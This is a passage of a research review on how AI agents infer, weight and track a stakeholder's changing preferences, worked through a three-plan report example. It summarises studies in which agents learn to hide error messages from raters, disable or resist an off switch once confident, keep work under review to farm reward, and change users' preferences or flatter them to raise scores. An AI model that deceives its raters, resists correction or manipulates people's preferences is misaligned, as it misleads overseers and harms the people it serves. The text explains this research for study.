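Comparisons with B would eventually separate them, but telling 72 per cent from 75 with any confidence would take more than a thousand choices. Even this works only because the table assumes that each person has the same β for every pair of plans.

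Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without any such assumption, behaviour does not reveal a person's reward function. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Even an agent that could predict the stakeholder perfectly in every situation would therefore not know what the stakeholder wanted. More environments helped with plan D, but they do not help here.

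Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data also fails, since several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, and another is that the person wants exactly whatever they happen to do. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of nearly the same complexity, in which the person has the opposite preferences and always tries to defeat them. Armstrong and Mindermann further conjecture that the sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because a realistic account of human bias would need so much detail.

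Their solution is to build in normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation cannot supply these assumptions. They note that people often agree about each other's mistakes, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. For ordinary delegation, the required assumption can be mild. Assuming that β is positive excludes the contrary stakeholder, and few employers would object to that. Assumptions about particular biases are riskier. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), which proposes an assistant that infers a person's biases and reward together, cites earlier work in which a wrong model of the biases led to poor inference about the reward.

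### Objectives that nobody measures

So far the agent has had a score for every objective and lacked only the weights. In office work it often lacks some of the scores too. Invoices record cost and calendars record time, but there is no similar record of quality.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this situation for an employer and a human worker in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can pay bonuses only for measurable results. When the tasks compete for effort, a larger bonus on the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. For example, teachers who earn more when test scores rise may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom show that if the unmeasured task is essential, and the worker would put in a reasonable effort without a bonus, the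 employer can do best by paying only a fixed wage.

That remedy relies on a worker who takes some care without being prompted. An agent motivated only by its reward would have no reason to do anything under a fixed wage. If its reward covers only cheapness and speed, it picks plan A whatever positive weights those two have. When the true quality weight is 0.7, this leaves the stakeholder 0.25 worse off than plan C would.

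Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when omitting some of what the principal values from an agent's reward leaves the principal worse off than before the agent started. They use the example of a content feed with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The operator's utility is the sum of the four attributes, and because users' attention is limited, the sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. The feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and the agent's reward covers only revenue and engagement. The agent first raises the total to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But it can increase its reward further by trading diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, the feed ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

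Their general theorem covers any fixed reward that omits at least one attribute. It guarantees that the principal's utility eventually falls below any given level, however low, under two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Roughly speaking, diminishing returns on every attribute are enough for this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If its minimum is fairly harmless, as with a dull report, the loss has a limit.

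One of three proposed remedies is for the agent to keep every attribute omitted from its reward at its current level, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. This is difficult because the agent must then avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed for it.

The principal can also keep revising the reward so that it always includes the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use. In the feed example, these are the attributes with the lowest values, so the operator should reward revenue and engagement at the start and step in when all four attributes reach 5. This works if the agent wastes no resources, moves slowly enough for the principal to keep up, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. If the agent may waste resources, the principal gets the best available guarantee by switching it off immediately.

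The third remedy combines the other two. The agent holds most attributes fixed, and the principal repeatedly has it give up some of the attribute that is least valuable at the margin to gain more of the one that is most valuable. Under further assumptions about the shapes of the utility function and the resource limit, this process reaches the best possible state, whereas the other remedies guarantee only some improvement.

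A reward can also go wrong if it includes something that the principal values only as a means. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach a large payoff, after which it spends a long time back in an ordinary state. If the reward gives even slight credit for the intermediate state, the agent may earn a higher average reward by staying there forever. Similarly, a manager agent with a small bonus for having work under review could keep work under review indefinitely.

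### Answers whose circumstances the agent does not know

Honest, careful answers can still mislead an agent that does not know the circumstances in which people gave them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the agent's data, such as who answered or which instructions they followed.

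It can arise with a single stakeholder. Suppose 60 per cent of the reports are routine, with a quality weight of 0.45, and the other 40 per cent go to the board, with a weight of 0.9. The agent sees the stakeholder's choices but not which kind of report each one concerned.

| Plan | Value for routine reports | Value for board reports | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.585 | 0.27 | 0.459 |
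| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.604 |

If the agent must use one plan for everything, C is the best on average and A the worst. But the stakeholder prefers A to B, B to C and A to C in 60 per cent of comparisons, because routine reports are more common. A standard reward model trained on these comparisons ranks A first and C last, the reverse of the correct order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method always ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. The count measures how often A wins but not by how much, so it leaves out the much larger size of A's losses on board reports.

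They also show that the standard method orders the options correctly if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every option. They prove that without some such condition, no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone. When the hidden context is the rater's identity, raters can also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as in other votes that use the Borda count.

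The simplest remedy is to record the context, in this case which reports are for the board. If people can give reliable numerical ratings, fitting a model to them recovers the averages. For cases where nobody recorded the context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of values for each option and treating a wide range as a warning.

In one test on comparisons of chatbot replies, some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the training data did not record which. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to get around safety rules. A model that estimated a range of scores for each reply, and used one near the bottom, did so for 13 per cent. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was 66 per cent, compared with 68 for the ordinary model. The method made the model cautious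 where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, but it did not find the correct weights for them.

### Raters who see only part of the work

A stakeholder who judges an agent's work usually sees a summary or a log and guesses the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what an agent learns from such judgements if its training method assumes that the rater saw everything. Their result follows from a simple identity:

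apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

The agent learns to maximise apparent value, which may lead it to a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. Lang and colleagues prove that when this happens, and what the rater sees is fully determined by the state, the rater must overestimate the agent's policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. They call the first outcome deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to make its good work visible.

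In one example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. When the log is empty, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater rarely suspects hiding, the agent learns to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent produces a long log that the rater dislikes reading. A suspicious rater teaches the agent to produce the long log every time.

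An agent could do better by modelling what the rater believes, but some ambiguity may remain. In the installation example, success looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's judgements determine only an average of the values of those two outcomes. Lang and colleagues tested this approach with a simulated rater whose beliefs the learning method knew exactly. In four test cases, the standard method never found the best policy. The method that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three, though one of those successes was luck according to their own theory. With a real person, the agent would have to estimate those beliefs. They prove that small errors in the estimate do little harm, but only when no ambiguity remains.

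### Assistance games and the value of a question

The agent can do more than observe. In an assistance game, the agent knows it is unsure of the reward, and the human knows the agent is trying to learn it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced these games and showed that they give people a reason to teach the agent.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of a human and a robot that make paperclips and staples. Let θ be the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.49, a human who considered only their own turn would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. The robot would conclude that the human wants staples and make 90, worth 45.9. By making one of each,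 the human loses 0.02 but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act as experts working alone, so it would misinterpret the actions of a human who was teaching. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot's regret was lower after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert demonstrations.

Once the agent can learn nothing more, it maximises expected reward by acting on the average of the weights it considers possible. This follows from the additive form of the reward. If the quality weight is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, A is worth 0.69 or 0.41, which averages 0.55, exactly its value at a weight of 0.5. B and C are each worth 0.5 at that weight, so the agent picks A. (An agent that wanted to guard against the worst case would pick B, which is worth 0.5 at either weight.)

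If the agent can ask for the weight before it acts, it picks A and earns 0.69 when the answer is 0.3, and it picks C and earns 0.66 when the answer is 0.7. The average is 0.675, so a truthful answer is worth 0.675 − 0.55 = 0.125, and the agent should ask if the question costs less than that. The average weight on cheapness is 0.25, so on a cost scale of $10,000 the break-even price is $5,000, and few questions cost a stakeholder that much.

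The same calculation shows when a question is not worth asking:

- If the agent has already seen the stakeholder choose A once, a truthful answer is worth only about 0.05, because the agent is less likely to be wrong.
- If the answer takes the form of a choice between A and C, with β = 5, it is worth about 0.07 instead of 0.125.
- If the weight could be only 0.1 or 0.4, the answer is worth nothing, since the agent would pick A in either case.

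The agent should therefore ask about what could change its decision, which may not be what it is most unsure of. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that asks about the aspects of a task that a person's earlier teaching covered poorly. When the robot could ask only a few questions, this method did up to 30.8 per cent better in simulation than a standard way of choosing them.

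Designers sometimes replace the value-of-information calculation with a fixed penalty, c, for each question. *PACT* (2026) trains a robot assistant with a reward of 1 for rightly staying silent, −1 for wrongly staying silent, 1 − c for a necessary question and −c for an unnecessary one. If a question is necessary with probability p, the expected reward is p − c for asking and 1 − 2p for staying silent, so the robot should ask when p exceeds (1 + c)/3. Even when c is zero, this robot stays silent unless p is above one third, whereas under the value-of-information calculation a question with no penalty never does harm. This built-in bias against interruptions may be sensible, but it means that the designer has decided how much the user's attention is worth.

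### Objections to assistance games

Assistance games appeal to safety researchers because an agent that is unsure of its objective has a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that such a robot gains by leaving its off switch alone, provided the human is not too irrational. In the running example, suppose the agent proposes plan A and the stakeholder may overrule it in favour of B. If the stakeholder never errs, the result is worth 0.595 on average, compared with 0.55 if the agent ignores them. With β = 5 the average falls to 0.551, so the veto hardly helps, and with β = 2 it falls to 0.536, which is worse than ignoring the stakeholder. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

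The incentive to defer also weakens as the agent learns, or believes it has learned, what the stakeholder wants. An agent that is certain the quality weight is 0.3 expects only to lose by letting a fallible stakeholder overrule plan A. This is harmless if the agent is right, but if its certainty comes from a wrong model of the stakeholder, it will resist correction when it needs it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also notes that an agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Defenders can reply that the agent should keep some probability on weights and kinds of error that its designers did not foresee. That helps, but the designers have to choose those probabilities well. A principal who must be able to stop the agent in every case needs a rule to that effect, in addition to the agent's uncertainty.

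Assistance games also treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about preferences, a principle that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out explicitly. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to any such agent. The game does include a model of how the human acts, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, but the agent cannot check that assumption by watching the human, so somebody else has to.

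A different objection is that people may not know their own weights. The original game assumes that they do from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops this assumption and has an assistant help simulated people who are still discovering which options they like. An assistant that modelled their learning improved results for all four kinds of suboptimal learner. An assistant that treated them as already knowing what they wanted could do worse than no assistant. So the framework can handle people who are still learning their weights, if the designer knows how they learn. It is less useful if, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, people form their weights only when they have to decide.

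Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their optimal solutions assume that the human and robot can agree on a joint strategy in advance. In the paperclip example, making one of each is a useful signal only if the robot expects the human to be signalling. A stakeholder who has never thought about how the agent interprets their choices will not send such signals, and an agent that looks for them in ordinary behaviour will draw false conclusions. A direct question avoids much of this problem, because both sides know that the answer is meant to inform.

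Other researchers avoid inferring a reward at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues that a slightly wrong reward function can lead to directly harmful behaviour, and proposes an assistant that tries to increase the human's empowerment, roughly their ability to influence what happens. Such an assistant can't get the weights wrong because it never estimates them, and the approach suits a robot that works beside someone and can leave the decisions to them. A manager agent, however, has to choose between plan A and plan C while the stakeholder is busy, so it needs some estimate of how much quality is worth.

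## Theory: which preferences to serve when they change

Suppose the agent knows the quality weight is 0.3 and has settled on plan A, and the weight then rises to 0.7. Plan A is now worth 0.41 to the stakeholder and plan C would be worth 0.66, so every further report under plan A adds 0.25 in regret. If the stakeholder changed their mind unprompted, the agent should clearly switch to C. The right choice is less clear if the agent caused the change or could reverse it.

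### Keeping up with drift

An agent can follow drift in the weights only if it keeps receiving evidence about them. An agent that stopped asking questions once it was sure of the answer will continue with plan A after the weights change. The agent must also discount old evidence. For example, a stakeholder might choose between A and C by the Boltzmann rule with β = 5. An agent that believes the weight is fixed, and has seen twenty choices made at 0.3, needs about eighteen more made at 0.7 before it considers 0.7 the more likely value.

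A moving average is a simple way to discount old evidence. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use one for a simulated assistant's picture of its user:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × latest reading

The learning rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest reading counts. If the true weight moves by a constant v at each step, the estimate eventually trails it by v/λ. If the quality weight rises by 0.01 per report, the estimate of an agent with λ = 0.1 trails by about 0.1, and the agent switches from A to C about ten reports late. With λ = 0.5, the estimate trails by only 0.02.

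Fast learning can cause wrong switches between plans when the readings are noisy. Suppose the weight jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 at once. With exact readings, the slow agent (λ = 0.1) produces nine more reports under plan A and the fast one (λ = 0.5) produces two, for a total regret of 2.25 against 0.5. If each reading instead has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the fast agent's estimate passes the switching point of 8/15 about twice in a hundred reports even while the weight stays at 0.3. Each wrong switch to C adds 0.35 to its regret. The slow agent almost never makes this mistake. After about 230 reports with no change in the weight, the regret from the fast agent's errors equals the 1.75 it avoided at the jump. The best λ therefore depends on how often the stakeholder's priorities change, and the agent has to estimate that from the same noisy readings.

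Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, which included the same six cases twice each. On average, the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. This could be because they were tired, which an agent should ignore, or because their views had settled, which it should follow. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show which explanation is right. They recommend collecting people's reasons as well, because an agent should give recent choices more weight if people have changed their minds, but use methods that resist noise if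 they haven't. For example, if a stakeholder mentions that the board will now read the reports, the agent learns more than it would from several more choices.

The signal also has to arrive while the agent can still change the plan. Suppose the weight has a one in four chance of jumping to 0.7 before work begins. Committing to plan A now has an expected value of 0.62, while keeping the option to switch has an expected value of 0.6825. The difference, 0.0625, is the chance of a change times the regret, and it is the most value the agent should give up for a contract it can cancel.

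### When the agent can change the preferences

All this assumes that the weights change independently of the agent's actions. Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has sets of situations s, actions a, and possible states of the person θ. A person's θ covers whatever affects their evaluations, including beliefs, moods and preferences, and each θ has its own reward function. Under the transition rule, the agent's action can change s, θ or both.

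Each θ can be used to evaluate any step, including steps at which the person has a different θ. For example, a stakeholder whose quality weight is 0.7 today can judge next month's report by that weight, even though their weight will be 0.3 when they get it.

In the model, drift is the course θ would take if the agent did nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probability of any course θ could take, whether by design or as a side effect. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person.

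Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. In their main example, an AI system can at each step either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob assigns a reward of 10 to a step in which the system does nothing and −100 to one in which it shows him conspiracy theories. Converted Bob assigns −100 and 100, respectively. Natural Bob therefore wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has already been converted, while converted Bob wants it always to show them.

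Most people side with natural Bob. But the same numbers also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer that could nudge her to exercise. Diana does not want the nudge while she is tired, but is glad of it once she is energised. Many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana, so the numbers alone cannot determine which state's preferences should count.

Storing the preferences in the state of the world, as Masters and colleagues do with U, does not help either. If the reward at each step uses the U of that step, the designer has already chosen, perhaps without noticing, to serve the current preferences.

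### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer could give the agent. In the table, R(θ, t) is the reward for step t as the person judges it in state θ, and θ₀, θₜ and θₑ are the person's states at the start, at step t and at the end. Bob starts in his natural state, and the agent plans at least three steps ahead. The other test case adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character also called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant could encourage him, but he would dislike being a poet once he became one.

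| Objective | What the agent maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(θₜ, t) | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Σ R(θₑ, t) | Converts him | Spurs him on until the last step |
| Initial | Σ R(θ₀, t) | Leaves him alone | Spurs him on |
| Natural shifts | Σ R(θ, t), averaged over the θ he would have had at step t without the agent | Leaves him alone | Spurs him on |
| Constrained real-time | Σ R(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the natural course of θ unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
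| Myopic | R(θₜ, t) for the present step only | Leaves him alone | Spurs him on |
| Privileged | Σ R(θ*, t) for a θ* that the designer picks | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No sum: a policy that every θ rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without a loss for another | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The case for real-time reward is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it, but the agent can earn more by changing that person's preferences. Over three steps, converting Bob earns −100 under his original preferences and then 100 twice under his new ones, for a total of 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. The agent may influence a person even when they would prefer inaction both before and after the change. In another example, the person values inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one state, and at 25 and 20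 in the other. The agent uses influence to keep them in the second state because it earns 20 a step that way, compared with 5 for inaction in the first.

The argument for final reward is that people often understand an experience better once it is over. But it leaves the agent even freer to change Bob's preferences than real-time reward does, because the earlier Bob's preferences don't count. A single step is enough to make converting him the better choice, since converted Bob rates his own conversion at 100, whereas natural Bob would have rated inaction at 10. A manager agent has the same incentive if its stakeholder grades the whole project at the end. On one reading, a chatbot also has it if it is trained on ratings people give after reading its answer, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter people.

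Initial reward leads to what the paper calls reward lock-in, in which the agent entrenches the preferences it started with. The objective looks safer than that because the agent seems to have no reason to change later preferences if they never enter the score. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learned his preferences, the agent keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him again. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because Bob, once converted, asks for more of the same. In the three-plan example, an agent fixed on a quality weight of 0.7 keeps choosing C after the stakeholder has drifted to 0.3, and the regret is 0.35 per report.

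Another fault, shown by Derek's case, is that the best way to satisfy someone's initial preference may be to change them so that they no longer have it. The agent then keeps encouraging Derek as a poet even though he hates his work.

The natural-shifts objective is meant to let people change their minds by serving the preferences they would have developed without the agent. Derek would have kept his ambition, so the agent still makes him an unhappy poet. Constrained real-time reward prevents this by forbidding any policy that alters the natural course of θ, but it also rules out helpful influence. A manager agent that reports errors in the cheap drafts will probably raise the stakeholder's weight on quality, so the constraint would forbid it from reporting them. Both objectives also require an estimate of what the stakeholder would have come to want without the agent, which nobody can observe.

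Privileged reward suits a designer who is convinced that the preferences a person has in one state, such as when calm and well informed, are the right ones to serve. If that choice is right, the objective can work well. But somebody has to make the choice for another person, and the agent may still satisfy the chosen preferences by moving the person out of the state in which they hold them, as it does with ambitious Derek.

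ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, avoids choosing among the states. Suppose the stakeholder would get plan B without the agent, and the quality weight could be 0.3 or 0.7. Plan A is worse than B at 0.7 and plan C is worse than B at 0.3, so ParetoUD doesn't allow the agent to use either every time. The agent can alternate between them over many reports, though, because the average is then 0.515 at a weight of 0.3 and 0.535 at 0.7, both above B's 0.5. In Bob's case no such compromise exists, so inaction is the only policy allowed. ParetoUD is useful when every possible self agrees that the status quo is bad, as with someone stuck between two careers who would be happier in either.

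### Long and short horizons

Another approach is myopic reward, which makes the agent ignore the future. Influencing people's preferences often lowers reward now and raises it later, so a myopic agent should have less reason to attempt it.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports the worry about long horizons. It applies to real-time reward in a simple setting with two preference states, no randomness, and an irreversible move from the first state to the second. If the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward after the move than it could without it, then every optimal policy makes the move when the horizon is long enough. The reward lost in making the move is fixed, while the gain grows with every further step.

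The three plans fit this setting if the agent's persuasion can permanently change the stakeholder's preferences. The best attainable score is 0.66 at a quality weight of 0.7 and 0.69 at 0.3, so an agent scored on current satisfaction gains 0.03 per report by persuading the stakeholder to care less about quality. Suppose the persuasion takes one report, which the agent delivers under plan A for a score of 0.41 instead of the 0.66 it would have scored under plan C. The agent recovers the 0.25 loss over the next nine reports, so persuasion raises the total score on any project of ten or more reports.

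The agent would have an incentive to keep shifting the weight past 0.3. The best attainable score is lowest at the weight where A and C tie, and it rises to 0.9 if the stakeholder cares only about quality or not about quality at all. People with a single priority are easier to satisfy, so real-time reward favours pushing the stakeholder towards having just one.

A horizon of nine reports would remove the incentive in this example, but a short horizon doesn't always help, because some influence takes only one step. A short horizon can also leave out later harm. A misleading headline wins a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks further ahead avoids it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In one constructed example, influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would introduce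 the problem.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. A recommender might pick each video by its predicted effect on viewing time for the whole session. It plans only one choice at a time, but if its operators keep retraining it on the results and its predictions become accurate enough, it converges on the policy that a long-horizon planner would find. A manager agent that chose each report to maximise the chance of a renewed contract would be in a similar position.

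### One scale for two sets of weights

The gain of 0.03 comes from comparing scores under two different sets of weights, each of which adds up to 1 only by convention. Suppose the designer measures satisfaction in money instead, using the earlier cost scale of $10,000. At a quality weight of 0.7, cheapness has a weight of 0.15, and a score of 0.66 is worth $44,000. At a quality weight of 0.3, cheapness has a weight of 0.35, and a score of 0.69 is worth about $19,700. The agent now loses by persuading the stakeholder to care less about quality. If the designer uses units of quality, the scores become 0.94 and 2.3, and the incentive to persuade is much stronger than with the original scores.

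Choices among plans cannot show which scale is right, as with the finance director and the editor, but here both parties are the same person at different times. Letting people rate the influence itself makes little difference, because if natural Bob lowers his rating of conversion from −100 to −10,000 to protect himself, converted Bob can raise his own numbers in reply. Initial reward, privileged reward and ParetoUD avoid this problem because they never compare one state's score with another's.

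### Past and future selves

Philosophers debated this question long before it arose for AI. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considers a man who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet but no longer cares. His youthful desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. Few people think the older man now has a reason to write poems. But anyone who dismisses past desires because they are past, yet counts future ones, has to explain why desires that don't exist yet should matter. Optimizing for initial reward would serve the young man's preferences, while optimizing for final reward would serve the older man's.

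Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which a person acts on a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Suppose the stakeholder's quality weight is 0.7 now and will be 0.3 later. If both selves count equally, the average weight is 0.5 and the agent picks plan A. If the present self counts for 60 per cent, the average is 0.54 and the agent picks plan C. The compromise also needs a weight for each self and a common scale for their utilities. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reconsidered the weights on their selves at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

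They conclude that there may be no definitive optimum when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and children in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve. The comparison is only partly apt, because a friend is not trained to maximize a score. Someone who trains a manager agent by reward has to choose a score, and must build the standard of acceptable conduct either into that score or into limits on what the agent may do to raise it.

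Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They regard influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself, though 18 per cent of respondents in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) opposed AI that tries to influence them. Their agent pursues an estimate of the person's well-being, but only through policies that meet several conditions. For example, conflict among the person's momentary wants, practical goals and deeper values must stay below a set tolerance, and the person, looking back at the end, must not reject how things went.

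On its own, the second condition has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob approves of his conversion once it has happened. The proposal therefore also depends on its limits on manipulation and false belief, and on whoever sets the tolerances. But unlike constrained real-time reward, it allows the manager agent to report the errors in the cheap drafts.

An agent that only tries to match its user's values can also influence them. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, people's values gradually adapt to a changing environment, while each person's assistant pulls them back towards its estimate of their values, which is a moving average of what they valued in the past. At the model's default settings and under steady drift, the user's values lag twice as far behind the environment as they would without the assistant. Raising the assistant's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 removes most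 of the extra lag.

The gap between the user and the assistant's picture of the user stays at v/λ however strong the pull is. A test of how well the assistant knows its user would therefore give the same result whether or not the assistant was holding the user back. The model contains no data about people, and it assumes that they do better when their values match their surroundings. But it describes a risk for a manager agent that follows drift slowly. By presenting cheap options to a stakeholder who has begun to care about quality, the agent may delay the change it is trying to track.

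## Studies of people: how well stated weights reflect what people want

An agent that tries to learn or track a stakeholder's weights has to rely on what the stakeholder says and chooses. The theory assumes that these statements and choices reflect the true weights, perhaps with random errors. Psychologists and decision analysts have tested that assumption since the 1970s, mostly by asking the same question in two forms, and have found that the form often changes the answer.

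### Ways of asking for weights

In direct rating, people state how important each objective is, for example by dividing 100 points among cost, speed and quality. In swing weighting, they state how much they would value moving each objective from its worst available level to its best. In a trade-off question, they state how much of one objective they would give up for a stated gain on another. In a pairwise choice, they pick one of two complete options, and the analyst infers the weights. Conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, fits weights to a person's judgements of many complete options.

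Suppose the available reports cost between $1,000 and $9,000, take between 4 and 20 days, and range from needing a full rewrite to being ready to publish. A swing-weighting interview could go as follows:

1. The interviewer describes a report that is worst on all three counts and asks which one the stakeholder would most like to move to its best level. The stakeholder picks quality, which gets 100 points.
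2. The interviewer asks how much the other improvements are worth by comparison. The stakeholder gives 60 points to cutting the price from $9,000 to $1,000, and 40 to cutting the time from 20 days to 4.
3. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for quality, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for speed.
4. The interviewer checks the result with a trade-off question. If value rises evenly along each scale, these weights imply that the stakeholder would pay about $5,300 extra to get the report in 4 days instead of 20. The stakeholder says $4,000 is the limit.

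The last answer implies that the gain in speed is worth half the gain in price, or 30 points instead of 40. Only the fourth step reveals this conflict, and the stakeholder can now revise the points or the $4,000.

The number an interviewer starts from can affect the weights. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, describes people who count up or down from the starting number in even steps. Someone asked to give 10 points to the least important of four objectives and work upwards might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. The same person, asked to give 100 to the most important and work downwards, might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. The ranking is identical, but the top objective gets a weight of 0.5 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. Pöyhönen concludes that people mostly report a rank order, which the method then treats as a measurement.

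Asking people to compare objectives in words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the weights then depend on how the method converts words to numbers. In one of Pöyhönen's experiments, one version of the method converted "strongly more important" to a ratio of 5 and another converted it to 2.33, yet people used the phrase about equally often in both (22 and 18 per cent of the time).

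### Weights that barely respond to the range

A weight should depend on the range of its scale. If the most expensive contractor drops out and prices now range from $1,000 to $5,000, the interview's improvement from the highest price to the lowest is worth half as much, so it should get 30 points instead of 60. A stakeholder who still gives it 60 has doubled the value of each dollar. The agent would then treat a day's delay as worth about $167 instead of the $333 implied by the original answers.

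In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the attribute ranges and found that people adjusted their weights by less than the theory requires. They measured the adjustment with an index that is 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they don't adjust at all. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports their results as running from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. The error was smaller when von Nitzsch and Weber inferred the weights by regression than when they asked people directly for ratios of importance.

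Stated weights reflect an attribute's range better when the question asks about that range. Fischer compared three methods in two experiments (*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, 1995). According to Monat, the range sensitivity index was 0.12 for direct rating, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions.

An index of 0.62 can still rank the wrong option first. Monat constructs a case in which a buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style, and chooses among three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive car is the best on everything except price. If each scale runs from the worst of the three cars to the best, and the buyer ignores the ranges, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7 points to 3, though it saves only $200. With fully adjusted weights,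 the most expensive car wins by about 8.2 to 1.8. With weights at an index of 0.62, the cheapest still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat chose the numbers to produce this failure, and accepts that in many decisions the error doesn't change the outcome.

One possible defence of direct rating is that people answer with their own sense of the usual range in mind, such as the prices they normally pay, and sensibly ignore the arrival or departure of one contractor. Monat takes roughly this view and recommends fixing each scale by the best and worst levels the person can imagine before using plain importance ratings. But von Nitzsch and Weber tested weights based on people's intuitive ranges and did not find them any better than the others. Even if the defence is right, an agent would still need to know which range the stakeholder had in mind.

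Conjoint analysis avoids asking people about importance, but its weights depend on how many levels of an attribute people see. *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance* compares five measures of importance, all of which respond to the attribute's range. Adding levels changed the conjoint weights about as much as tripling the range did, although extra steps between the same two prices should not make price matter more.

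### Weights that grow when an objective is split

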